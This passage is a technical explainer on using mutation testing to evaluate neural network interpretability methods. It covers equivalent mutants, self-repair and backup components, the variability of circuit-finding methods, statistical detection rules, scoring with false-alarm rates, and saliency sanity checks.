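| Outputs unchanged | Hidden neurons in a different order. Neither software tests nor an explanation should change. | The token counter's mutant C, which bypasses the MLP. Software tests cannot detect it, but an explanation of the mechanism should change. |
| Outputs changed | A higher output bias for an unrelated word. Software tests can detect it, but an explanation of the induction circuit should stay the same. | A previous-token head that copies from two places back. Software tests can detect it, and an explanation of the head's job should change. |

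Mutants like C, which a software tester would discard, are among the most informative here because a method cannot detect them just by reacting to a change in behavior. Mutants with different outputs but the same mechanism test whether a method wrongly reports a new mechanism just because the outputs changed.

Exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, provides a small example. The two networks below use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

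**network 1 = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)**

**network 2 = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)**

Both networks give the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. Network 1 counts the ones and cancels the count if it reaches two, while network 2 checks whether either input is larger than the other, so a correct description of one would be false of the other. Their outputs also differ for some inputs between 0 and 1. For example, when a and b are both 0.5, network 1 outputs 1 and network 2 outputs 0. The tester therefore has to state which inputs to compare before calling the outputs unchanged.

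### Different weights, same mechanism

A tester can use algebra to construct mutants that are certain to leave the mechanism unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 adds 3 × ReLU(2x) to the output. Multiplying the input weight by 4 and dividing the output weight by 4 gives 0.75 × ReLU(8x), which is the same for every x because ReLU(4z) = 4 × ReLU(z). Any positive factor works, as long as the tester also multiplies the unit's bias by it.

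| Measurement at x = 1 | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the unit | 2 | 8 |
| Gradient of the output with respect to the activation | 3 | 0.75 |
| Activation × gradient | 6 | 6 |
| Drop in output when the tester ablates the unit to zero | 6 | 6 |

A method that scores units by activation would now give this one four times its earlier score, and a method that uses the gradient alone would give it a quarter of its earlier score. Both changes would be false alarms. Edge attribution patching multiplies a difference in activation by a gradient, so its scores stay the same.

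GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, and the rescaling is not exact for that function. But the tester can multiply an attention head's value matrix, which extracts the information to be copied, by a constant and divide the head's output matrix by the same constant. This rescaling is exact because nothing nonlinear lies between the two matrices.

Reordering the neurons in a layer also preserves the function, provided that each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. Even a layer of 10 neurons can be reordered this way into 3,628,800 arrangements. If neuron 3 becomes neuron 7, an explanation that referred to neuron 3 should refer to neuron 7 in the mutant. The tester can restore the original numbering before comparing the explanations, and any difference that remains is a false alarm. The same applies to swapping two complete attention heads. Swapping only their output matrices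 does change the function, because each head's values are then multiplied by a matrix meant for the other head.

These facts also allow a check much like the compiler's. The tester rescales every ReLU unit in both networks so that the squares of its input weights add up to 1, sorts the units by a fixed rule, and compares the results. If they match, apart from rounding, the networks compute the same function in the same way, but a mismatch doesn't settle whether they do.

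Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made another harmless edit. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it. For a neuron with input weight w and bias b,

**w(x + m) + (b − wm) = wx + b**

so all the activations stay the same. They tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits, shifting the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Maps based on gradients alone did not change. Maps that multiply the gradient by the input did, because the input itself had changed. With w = 2, x = 0.5 and m = −1, for example, the score goes from 1 to −1. When the researchers used a checkerboard pattern as the shift, the checkerboard appeared in several methods' maps of a digit.

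Some of these changes are arguably not errors. The integrated gradients method scores each pixel relative to a baseline image. Its maps changed when the baseline was all zeros, but not when it was a black image. After the shift, zero means white instead of black, so the digit was being compared with a different image and a different map was reasonable. A tester who uses this edit should shift the baseline along with the inputs, because the explanation should stay the same if the difference between them does.

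### Whether explanations should depend on the implementation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues for *implementation invariance*, the requirement that an attribution method give identical results for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. The authors reason that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, so a network's internal details should not affect it. A network with more parameters than it needs can also learn the same function with different weights, depending on its initialization, and they think this should not change the attributions.

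Integrated gradients meets the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores, because it uses only the gradients of the output with respect to the input. These depend on the function and not on how the network computes it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores back through the layers by special rules, so they can score equivalent networks differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP among the other methods that meet the requirement.

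A method that obeys the axiom must return the same explanation for mutant C as for the original token counter, although the MLP no longer contributes in the mutant. This is correct for input attribution, which explains only which inputs mattered, and a tester of such methods should treat every mutant with unchanged outputs as equivalent. But a method that claims to explain how the network used those inputs would fail on mutant C if it obeyed the axiom.

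A method of that sort needs a narrower invariance, to rescaling and reordering but not to a change of algorithm. Exactly which alterations it should ignore depends on what the explanation claims. For example, the rescaling above makes "this unit's activation is 2" false but doesn't affect whether "this unit detects quotation marks" is true.

### Components that compensate for one another

Redundant components make it harder to say whether an edit changed the mechanism. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later layer often partly made up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) measured this *self-repair* for single attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2,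 the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small normally scores the correct name 2.57 points above the wrong one on the indirect-object task. Ablating the circuit's three main name-mover heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. A mutant without those three heads behaves almost like the original but relies on different components, so a circuit-finding method should now list the backup heads.

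Deleting a backup is a harder case. Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main heads are working, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation and gradient as an irrelevant component and, like that component, have no effect when ablated. A method that relies only on these measurements could not detect the deletion. If the explanation only lists the heads that the intact model uses, it is still true and the mutant is equivalent. If it also describes how the model responds to damage, the deletion has made it false.

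To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, with and without the main heads in place, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are missing. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Before declaring a mutant equivalent, a tester can similarly ablate the main components in both the original and the mutant and check whether the outputs now differ.

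Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups are dormant. They studied how language models judge statements true or false, and varied the strength λ of an important internal signal. Its normal value is λ = 1, at λ = 0 it carries no information about the answer, and at λ = −1 it points to the opposite answer. Most of the later components they examined contributed to the correct answer according to a straight line:

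**contribution = own + γλ**

A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*. For example, with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3, the component normally contributes −0.2, which works against the correct answer. When an ablation removes the signal, the component contributes 0.1. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the ablation.

Of 81 components in four models, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, the line fitted seven of the ten indirect-object heads that the researchers could test, all of them counterweights. If backups generally work this way, deleting one changes the intact model's outputs slightly, so the mutant is not strictly equivalent. But the researchers chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so other backups may behave differently.

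Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for replacements after removing a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. It found no compact replacement in any of them, although it could have missed one spread across many components.

### Networks with several correct explanations

Even a tiny network can have dozens of circuits that explain it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or. They then tested its subcircuits one by one and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, with neurons read as logic gates such as AND and OR.

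They then used interchange interventions to look for two exclusive-or algorithms in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, though it fell when a network had to learn several functions at once.

The number of circuits is partly due to a lenient standard, which accepted any circuit that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, even if the whole network did not depend on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard could require a causal reason for leaving each component out. They also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each makes useful predictions.

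Under the lenient standard, a mutant can be equivalent for one method and not for another, even if both look for circuits. Suppose an edit breaks 30 of the 85 circuits. A method that had returned one of those 30 should now return a different explanation, because its old one is false. The mutant is equivalent for a method that had returned one of the other 55, since that explanation is still correct. The tester must therefore check each mutant against the explanation the method gave before the edit, or use only edits that break all 85.

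### Proving equivalence in small networks

The undecidability proof depends on programs that may run forever, so it doesn't apply to neural networks, where one pass takes a fixed number of steps. Networks are still hard to check because they have so many possible inputs. Verification software avoids testing each input by calculating bounds on the outputs over a whole region of inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such software to find circuits in image classifiers. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input, and have the verifier try to prove that

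**‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region**

where δ is the largest difference they allow. The region contains every image that differs only slightly from one of a chosen set. Starting with the whole network, the algorithm tries to remove each component in turn, and leaves it out if the proof still succeeds. The researchers compared this with a version that checks only sampled images.

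| Images | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (airport runways) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

Every circuit found using proofs held over the whole region, and these circuits were only slightly larger than those found without proofs. Finding a circuit with a related guarantee, which covers a range of replacement values for the ablated components, took up to 90 minutes. These times are for complete searches with many proofs, so a single comparison should be much faster.

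Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the network it came from. A tester could compare a mutant with the original network in the same way, and a proof would then show that their outputs stay within δ of each other throughout the region. To check the mechanism, the tester could compare the original's circuit with the mutant. If the circuit does not reproduce the mutant's outputs, the old explanation is false for the mutant.

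If the old circuit does reproduce the mutant's outputs, the tester still has to check that every component is necessary. In mutant C, the old circuit of an MLP and an attention layer still gives the right outputs, but so does the attention layer alone. Only a second check, with the MLP removed, would show that the model no longer needs it.

A proof doesn't cover inputs outside the region or differences smaller than δ. Verifiers also use approximations to save time, so they can fail to prove that two equivalent networks are equivalent. If a verifier neither proves nor disproves equivalence, the tester should record the mutant as undecided, because how the tester counts it affects the score.

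Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the largest models. For a language model, the tester usually has to rely on sampled inputs instead, but in the image experiments agreement on samples often did not extend to nearby inputs. Mutants made by rescaling or reordering avoid this problem because they are algebraically equivalent to the original, whatever the model's size.

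## Deciding whether the method noticed, and computing the score

After setting aside the equivalent mutants, the tester runs the interpretability method on the rest and decides which ones the method detected. This is harder to judge than in software testing, where a test either passes or fails, because an explanation can change a little or a lot, in the right part or the wrong one, and even when the mechanism has not changed.

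### Four grades of detection

In the earlier induction circuit example, the previous-token head now copies from two places back. If the method labels each head with its job, the tester could ask four questions about the new explanation.

| Grade | What the tester checks | In the example | What success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | The new explanation differs from the old one | At least one label is different | The method's output depends on the model |
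| Right place | The difference is in the part that the edit made false | The altered head's label has changed and the others have not | The method can locate changes of this kind |
| Correct description | The new statement is true of the mutant | The new label is "copies from two places back" | The method can identify what the altered part now does |
| Correct prediction | The explanation helps someone predict the mutant's behaviour on new inputs | For D E F G D E, the reader predicts G instead of F | The explanation is useful for predicting this model on inputs of this kind |

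"Any change" is a weak standard, because a method with random output would meet it. To apply "right place", the tester has to write down beforehand which statement the edit makes false. Software engineers call an expected relationship of this kind a metamorphic relation, and use it when they cannot specify the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies the idea to attribution methods, and a method fails if its explanation does not change as expected.

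"Correct description" requires a true account of the altered part, which the tester may lack if the mutant came from retraining.

Researchers already judge explanations by "correct prediction", which they call *simulatability*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, and predict what the model will do when the input changes.

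The predictor might guess correctly without the explanation, so *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has it answer first without the explanation and then with it, and counts only the improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also measures improvement over a baseline, and finds that language models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit for the two models they studied. After they trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The result therefore depends on the predictor. A predictor that is itself a language model may also answer without using the explanation.

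In a mutation test, the explanation of the unaltered model can serve as a stricter baseline. The predictor tries to predict the mutant's outputs with the old explanation and then with the new one. The tester should use inputs on which the two models disagree. Otherwise, if the models agree on 95% of inputs, a perfect explanation of the unaltered model would score 95%.

Some mutants always produce the same output as the original, such as the token counter's mutant C, which bypasses the MLP. For these, the predictor has to predict the effect of an intervention. The old explanation implies that ablating the MLP ruins the output, while a correct new one implies that ablating it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating every explanation as a simplified model that should answer questions about interventions as well as ordinary outputs.

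A method can also predict correctly while attributing the change to the wrong component. In the induction example, suppose the explanation leaves the previous-token head's label unchanged and instead describes the induction head as now attending one position too far ahead. That explanation would still lead to the correct prediction, G. The tester should therefore report each grade separately.

### How much explanations vary on an unaltered model

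Circuit-finding methods often give different results for the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using a refined version of edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They tested three language tasks, including indirect object identification and Greater-Than.

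They measured similarity with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, have an index of 50/150, or about 0.33. They also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What differed between runs | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
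|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws examples from the dataset at random, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. Resampling alone reduced the average overlap to 0.561. If a tester altered a model, ran the method once on each version and got an overlap of 0.56, the alteration might not be the cause.

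The instability starts with the effects of single connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of ablating a connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. For the faster gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The method averages these noisy scores and applies a cut-off, so a tiny difference in a score can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

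Changing the method's settings altered the circuits even more. For Greater-Than on the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections and an index of 0.086, or 3 shared connections out of 35 distinct ones. For indirect objects, two circuits shared 1 connection out of 14, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither was a good explanation.

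In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried far more settings on a single case, the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The study combined options for seven choices, such as how to ablate and how to measure success, taking every option from published software. The software returned a circuit for 7,561 combinations, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how widely the computation is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

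Very little of this disagreement came from the choice of example prompts. When Mahale compared only combinations that used the same prompt sample, the disagreement rate fell from 73.2% to 73.1%. Holding the success measure constant reduced it to 59.4%. The grid does include many tiny circuits, and a third of those analysed had just 10 connections. A mutation tester can avoid most of this variation by using the same settings for the original and the mutant, but the score then applies only to those settings.

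*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of unstable explanations that call for different remedies. One is estimation error, which occurs when the method was given too few examples, so more data or more runs will help. The other is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well, as in the exclusive-or networks, and no amount of data can narrow them to one.

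### Differences that depend on the level of comparison

Whether two circuits look different also depends on what the tester compares. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an experiment in which five Pythia models (open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence. The researchers ran ACDC separately on sequences of rare, common and mid-frequency words, three times for each frequency range.

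In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency range and 0.366 between circuits from different ranges. The difference of 0.019 was statistically reliable (95% interval 0.008 to 0.030) and might suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers then tested what the circuits could do by adding the connections found in only one frequency range to the core that all the circuits shared. In the largest model, these supposedly specialised connections improved accuracy on the other ranges 97% as much as on their own. Circuits from repeated runs on the same range also worked equally well on each other's test data, though only 21–27% of their connections appeared in all three runs. The researchers concluded that the circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation.

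The negative result for word frequency could have meant only that the tests were insensitive, so they also checked that the tests could find a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components in six of the models. In those six, the same analysis found differences in both structure and function.

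Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2, where the circuits' behavior agreed little more than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, Mahale varied the algorithm's settings and kept circuits of very uneven quality. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the algorithm and its settings fixed, and nearly all its circuits preserved at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A tester therefore has to run different circuits to find out whether they are interchangeable.

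For a mutation test, this means trying each circuit on both models. The original's circuit still works in mutant C, so that trial doesn't reveal the difference between the models. Trying the mutant's circuit, which is attention alone, in the original does reveal it, because the circuit fails there without the MLP output that attention needs.

Comparing whole components can hide changes in the connections between them. Researchers often judge a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. If a mutation makes a head read from a different source, the circuit may still contain the same components. A tester who compares lists of components would then record the mutant as a survivor,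 even if the method found the new connection.

The handling of ties can affect the score. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, and compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. On problems that both solved, the two models' ten highest-ranked attention heads had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by list order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same. A fixed order could therefore make an original and its mutant look alike because the program fills both top-ten lists with the same tied heads.

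They also compared groups of connections. The overlap between the two models was 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random with the same scores. Repeated runs on one model gave 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75–0.77 for the sparse model, so the high overlap is little evidence of stability. An overlap figure needs a random baseline at the same level of comparison.

### Setting the threshold

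Méloux and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A single figure can't serve as the threshold for detecting mutants, because normal variation differs between methods, models and tasks. The tester has to measure it for the case at hand, by running the method several times on the unaltered model and several times on the mutant, with a fresh sample of inputs each time. One measure of the difference is then

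**gap = average overlap between runs on the same model − average overlap between runs on different models**

If the edit made no difference, the label "original" or "mutant" on each run is arbitrary. The tester can shuffle the labels many times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. That fraction is the p-value. With three runs per model, there are only 10 ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.1. With ten runs per model there are 92,378 ways, so it can be much lower. *CircuitKIT* rediscovers each circuit on three samples, which gives a rough idea of stability but is too few for this test.

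If the method has no randomness and the inputs never change, two runs on the original will be identical, so any difference in the mutant was caused by the edit. That difference doesn't necessarily count as detection, because the edit may only have pushed a borderline connection across the cut-off. Repeating the comparison on new inputs shows whether the difference persists.

A reliable gap does not prove that there is a new mechanism, as the experiment with rare and common words showed, so the tester needs another threshold, set using control mutants. For example, the tester could measure the gap for 19 control mutants and use the largest as the threshold. A 20th control from the same process would then have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. The tester should measure the false-alarm rate on separate controls, because the ones used to set the threshold can't exceed it.

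Another approach is to reduce the variation before comparing anything. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the examples and let the runs vote on each component. A component is in the circuit if its share of the votes exceeds a threshold τ, out if the share against it exceeds τ, and undecided otherwise. If each subset omits any given example with probability p, the decisions provably stay the same (with high confidence) after any r changes to the dataset, where

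**r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down**

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, the decisions stay the same after any five additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. A mutation tester could count a component as changed only if it moves from in to out or the reverse. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the model's weights, so the tester still needs control mutants.

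### Statistical rules from neural network testing

Researchers who mutate a network's training program met this problem earlier, because every retraining gives a different network. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed the statistical rule that DeepCrime adopted. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), DeepCrime by default trains the original 20 times and each mutant 20 times. It then compares the two sets of accuracies on the test data. *MuFF* (2025), which uses the same rule for mutants made after training, writes it as

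**detected if p-value < α and effect size ≥ β**

The effect size is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by their standard deviation. A common choice is α = 0.05 and β = 0.5. The second condition is meant to exclude differences that are statistically significant but trivial, though it can be lenient. One digit classifier had an average accuracy of 99.15% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, so a drop of 0.03 points would meet the condition.

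Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol showed in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that the verdict can depend on which 20 networks the tester happens to train. They trained 200 copies of that digit classifier normally and 200 more for each of five mutations that removed part of the training data. Then they repeatedly drew 20 normal and 20 mutated copies and applied DeepCrime's rule.

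| Training data removed | How often the rule reported a mutant |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is about what a significance level of 0.05 should produce. The middle of the table shows a more serious problem: two testers with identical programs and test data would often disagree. In DeepCrime's published networks, the rule detected the 9.29% mutant but missed the 12.38% one, although their chances of detection are almost equal.

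Tambon and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of detection instead of giving a single verdict. They repeat the test N = 100 times on random draws. If k of the tests report a mutant, a uniform prior on the probability gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) posterior. With k = 45, its mean is 46/102, or 0.45. They average this posterior over 100 resamplings of the trained networks, then compute a ratio R that is above 1 if the result looks more like "always detected" than "never detected". The mutation score is the share of mutants with R above a chosen threshold.

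The score depends heavily on the detection rule. DeepCrime's single test detects three of the five mutants in the table, for a score of 0.6. With the conservative threshold that Tambon and colleagues suggest, R ≥ 1.15, only the largest mutation counts as detected, and the score is 0.2.

Their procedure needs about 200 trained networks per mutant. Someone testing an interpretability method can edit a trained model directly and rerun the method instead of the training, but that can also take a lot of compute. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracting 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 200 runs on each of 100 mutants would take nearly 200,000 GPU-hours. Faster gradient-based methods make repetition much more practical.

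Another flaw in DeepCrime's rule is that adding tests can make a detected mutant count as undetected. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on digit images, where 800 test images were enough to detect a mutant but 900 were not. The rule uses only overall accuracy, so extra images on which both networks vary at random can hide a difference that the first 800 revealed.

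Kim and colleagues instead test each input separately. Suppose 17 of 20 original networks classify an image correctly, but only 11 of 20 mutated networks do. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of network were equally accurate on that image. That probability is 0.082, which is above the 0.05 threshold for significance. With 18 correct originals it would be 0.031, and the image would count as a killing input. One killing input is enough to detect the mutant. Adding images never removes a killing input, so it cannot lower the score. Because this makes detection easy, Kim and colleagues also count the killing inputs and let the tester require more than one. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) also tests inputs individually, but records the share of retrained networks on which each input reveals the mutant.

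The new rule has a drawback that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. Because extra inputs can never remove a detection, they can never remove a false alarm. Suppose 500 images each have a 1% chance of looking significant when nothing has changed. If the images are independent, the chance of at least one false killing input is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. Kim and colleagues propose no correction for testing many inputs and leave experiments with the new rule to future work. A tester could choose the required number of killing inputs by applying the rule to two sets of unaltered networks.

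The per-input test adapts well to interpretability if we replace "the network classifies the image correctly" with "the head appears in the circuit". If a head appears in 17 of 20 runs on the original and 11 of 20 on the mutant, the p-value is again 0.082. This one test is enough if the tester named the head in advance, but a tester who searches all 144 heads of GPT-2 small could find about seven significant changes by chance.

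Dropping undetected mutants from a mutation test would remove every failure, so any method would score 100%. *Deep4ge* (2026), a dataset of faulty training runs, drops the mutants that DeepCrime's rule does not detect, on the grounds that they are probably equivalent. That may be reasonable for building a dataset of faults.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester makes 100 mutants of a model, all meant to change its mechanism, and runs a method that labels each attention head with its job. Under the "right place" grade, a mutant counts as detected if the label that the edit made false changes in significantly more runs on the mutant than on the unaltered model.

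The method detects 62 mutants, and 38 survive. Ten of the survivors prove to be equivalent, so the score is

**62 ÷ (100 − 10) = 62/90 = 0.69**

Software testers need to look for equivalent mutants only among the survivors. An interpretability method might also report a change where none occurred, so the tester has to check every mutant for equivalence, ideally before running the method. Suppose none of the 62 mutants is equivalent.

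If the 90 mutants are a random sample of the alterations the tester could have made, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the score is about 0.59 to 0.78. This interval is too narrow if many of the mutants alter the same head, because testing them is then closer to measuring one mutant repeatedly.

Of the 28 other survivors, the tester can show that 10 changed the mechanism, but can't decide about the other 18. If none of the 18 is equivalent, the score stays at 62/90, or 0.69. If all 18 are, it is 62/72, or 0.86. The tester should report the whole range. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens it to about 0.59 to 0.92.

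The tester also makes 20 control mutants, and the method reports a change in three of them. The false-alarm rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36%. Controls made by rescaling or reordering are easy to make, so there is little reason to stop at 20. With 30 false alarms in 200 controls, the interval would narrow to about 11% to 21%.

A mutation score means little without this second figure:

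| Method | Mutation score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The method in the example | 0.69 | 15% |
| Always reports a change | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reports a change at random, 69% of the time | about 0.69 | about 69% |
| Never reports a change | 0 | 0% |

The method that always reports a change has a perfect mutation score, and the one that guesses has the same score as the method in the example, so only the false-alarm rate can distinguish them.

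The false alarms also suggest that some of the 62 detections were accidental. If the method detects a share q of the mutants for the right reason, and reports a change in 15% of the others by accident, then q + 0.15 × (1 − q) = 0.69. This gives q = 0.63, or about 57 real detections and 5 accidental ones. The calculation assumes that accidental detections are as common on mutants as on controls.

### Scores by operator

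The single score of 0.69 hides large differences between kinds of alteration. Suppose the 100 mutants came from four operators:

| Operator | Made | Equivalent | Undecided | Detected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence a head | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Swap the output matrices of two heads | 20 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Make a head read from a different source | 29 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.64–0.76 |
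| Change the position a head copies from | 26 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 0.15–0.50 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 18 | 62 | 0.69–0.86 |

The method always detects when a head stops working, but it usually misses a head that still works but does something different. This makes it unreliable for finding out what a head does, even though its overall score looks respectable. More work on equivalence would help most with the last operator, which accounts for 14 of the 18 undecided mutants in the table.

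The total score depends on how many mutants of each kind the tester chose to make. If the tester silenced another 100 heads and the method detected every change, the score would rise to 162/190, or 0.85, even though the method hadn't improved. The score that DeepCrime's developers proposed avoids this problem by treating each operator separately.

False alarms need the same breakdown. Suppose 15 of the 20 controls were rescalings and reorderings, and the other five changed an output bias for an unrelated word. If all three false alarms came from those five, the method may be reacting to changes in the model's outputs rather than in its mechanism. That would also cast doubt on its detections, because most of the mutants change the outputs too.

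### What a report should state

Sheng and Fu end with a list of choices that every circuit study should disclose, including the rule for ties and the random baseline. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main experiment and logged every departure from it. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* likewise recommends fixing the set of mutants before seeing any results. For a mutation test of an interpretability method, the report should state:

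- the model, its reference mechanism, and the evidence for that mechanism
- the method's version and settings, including its input examples, cut-off and rule for ties
- whether the method explained the unaltered model correctly
- the mutation operators, the size of each alteration, and how the tester chose the mutants
- which statement each alteration makes false, as written down before the method ran
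- how the tester looked for equivalent mutants, and how many remained undecided
- the grade of detection, the level of comparison, and the random baseline at that level
- the number of runs per model, how much the explanations of the unaltered model varied, and the threshold that followed from this
- the numbers of detected, surviving, equivalent and undecided mutants for each operator, with the range of possible scores and an interval for sampling error
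- the number and kinds of control mutants, and the false-alarm rate for each kind, with its interval
- what the tester did when the method crashed or returned nothing, which can be common (in Mahale's study, 52% of the combinations that ran gave no circuit)
- any departures from the original plan, and whether the tester had already seen the results they affected
- a list of the surviving mutants, each of which shows only that the method missed that particular change

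## Testing methods on models with randomised weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers destroys everything the network learned. It is the largest mutation a tester can make, and the one researchers use most. In software testing terms, it is an easy mutant to detect, like a variable that starts at 1000 instead of 0. Any sound interpretability method should detect it, but several popular methods did not.

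### The original design

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They thought researchers were judging saliency maps too much by their looks. An edge detector finds the outlines in a picture without using a neural network, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. A map that neatly outlines a bird may therefore reveal nothing about how the network recognised the bird.

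Their first test randomises the model's weights in a cascade:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Give the top layer (the one nearest the output) new random weights, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the others intact. This shows which layers the map depends on.

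Their other test randomises the training data. They shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compare the maps for this network with those for a normally trained one. If a method gave the same explanation for a diagnosis from a CT scan after the network had learned random diagnoses, it could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

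Since retraining alone can change a network's weights, a careful tester would also compare two networks trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using several measures. The Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance, and they computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

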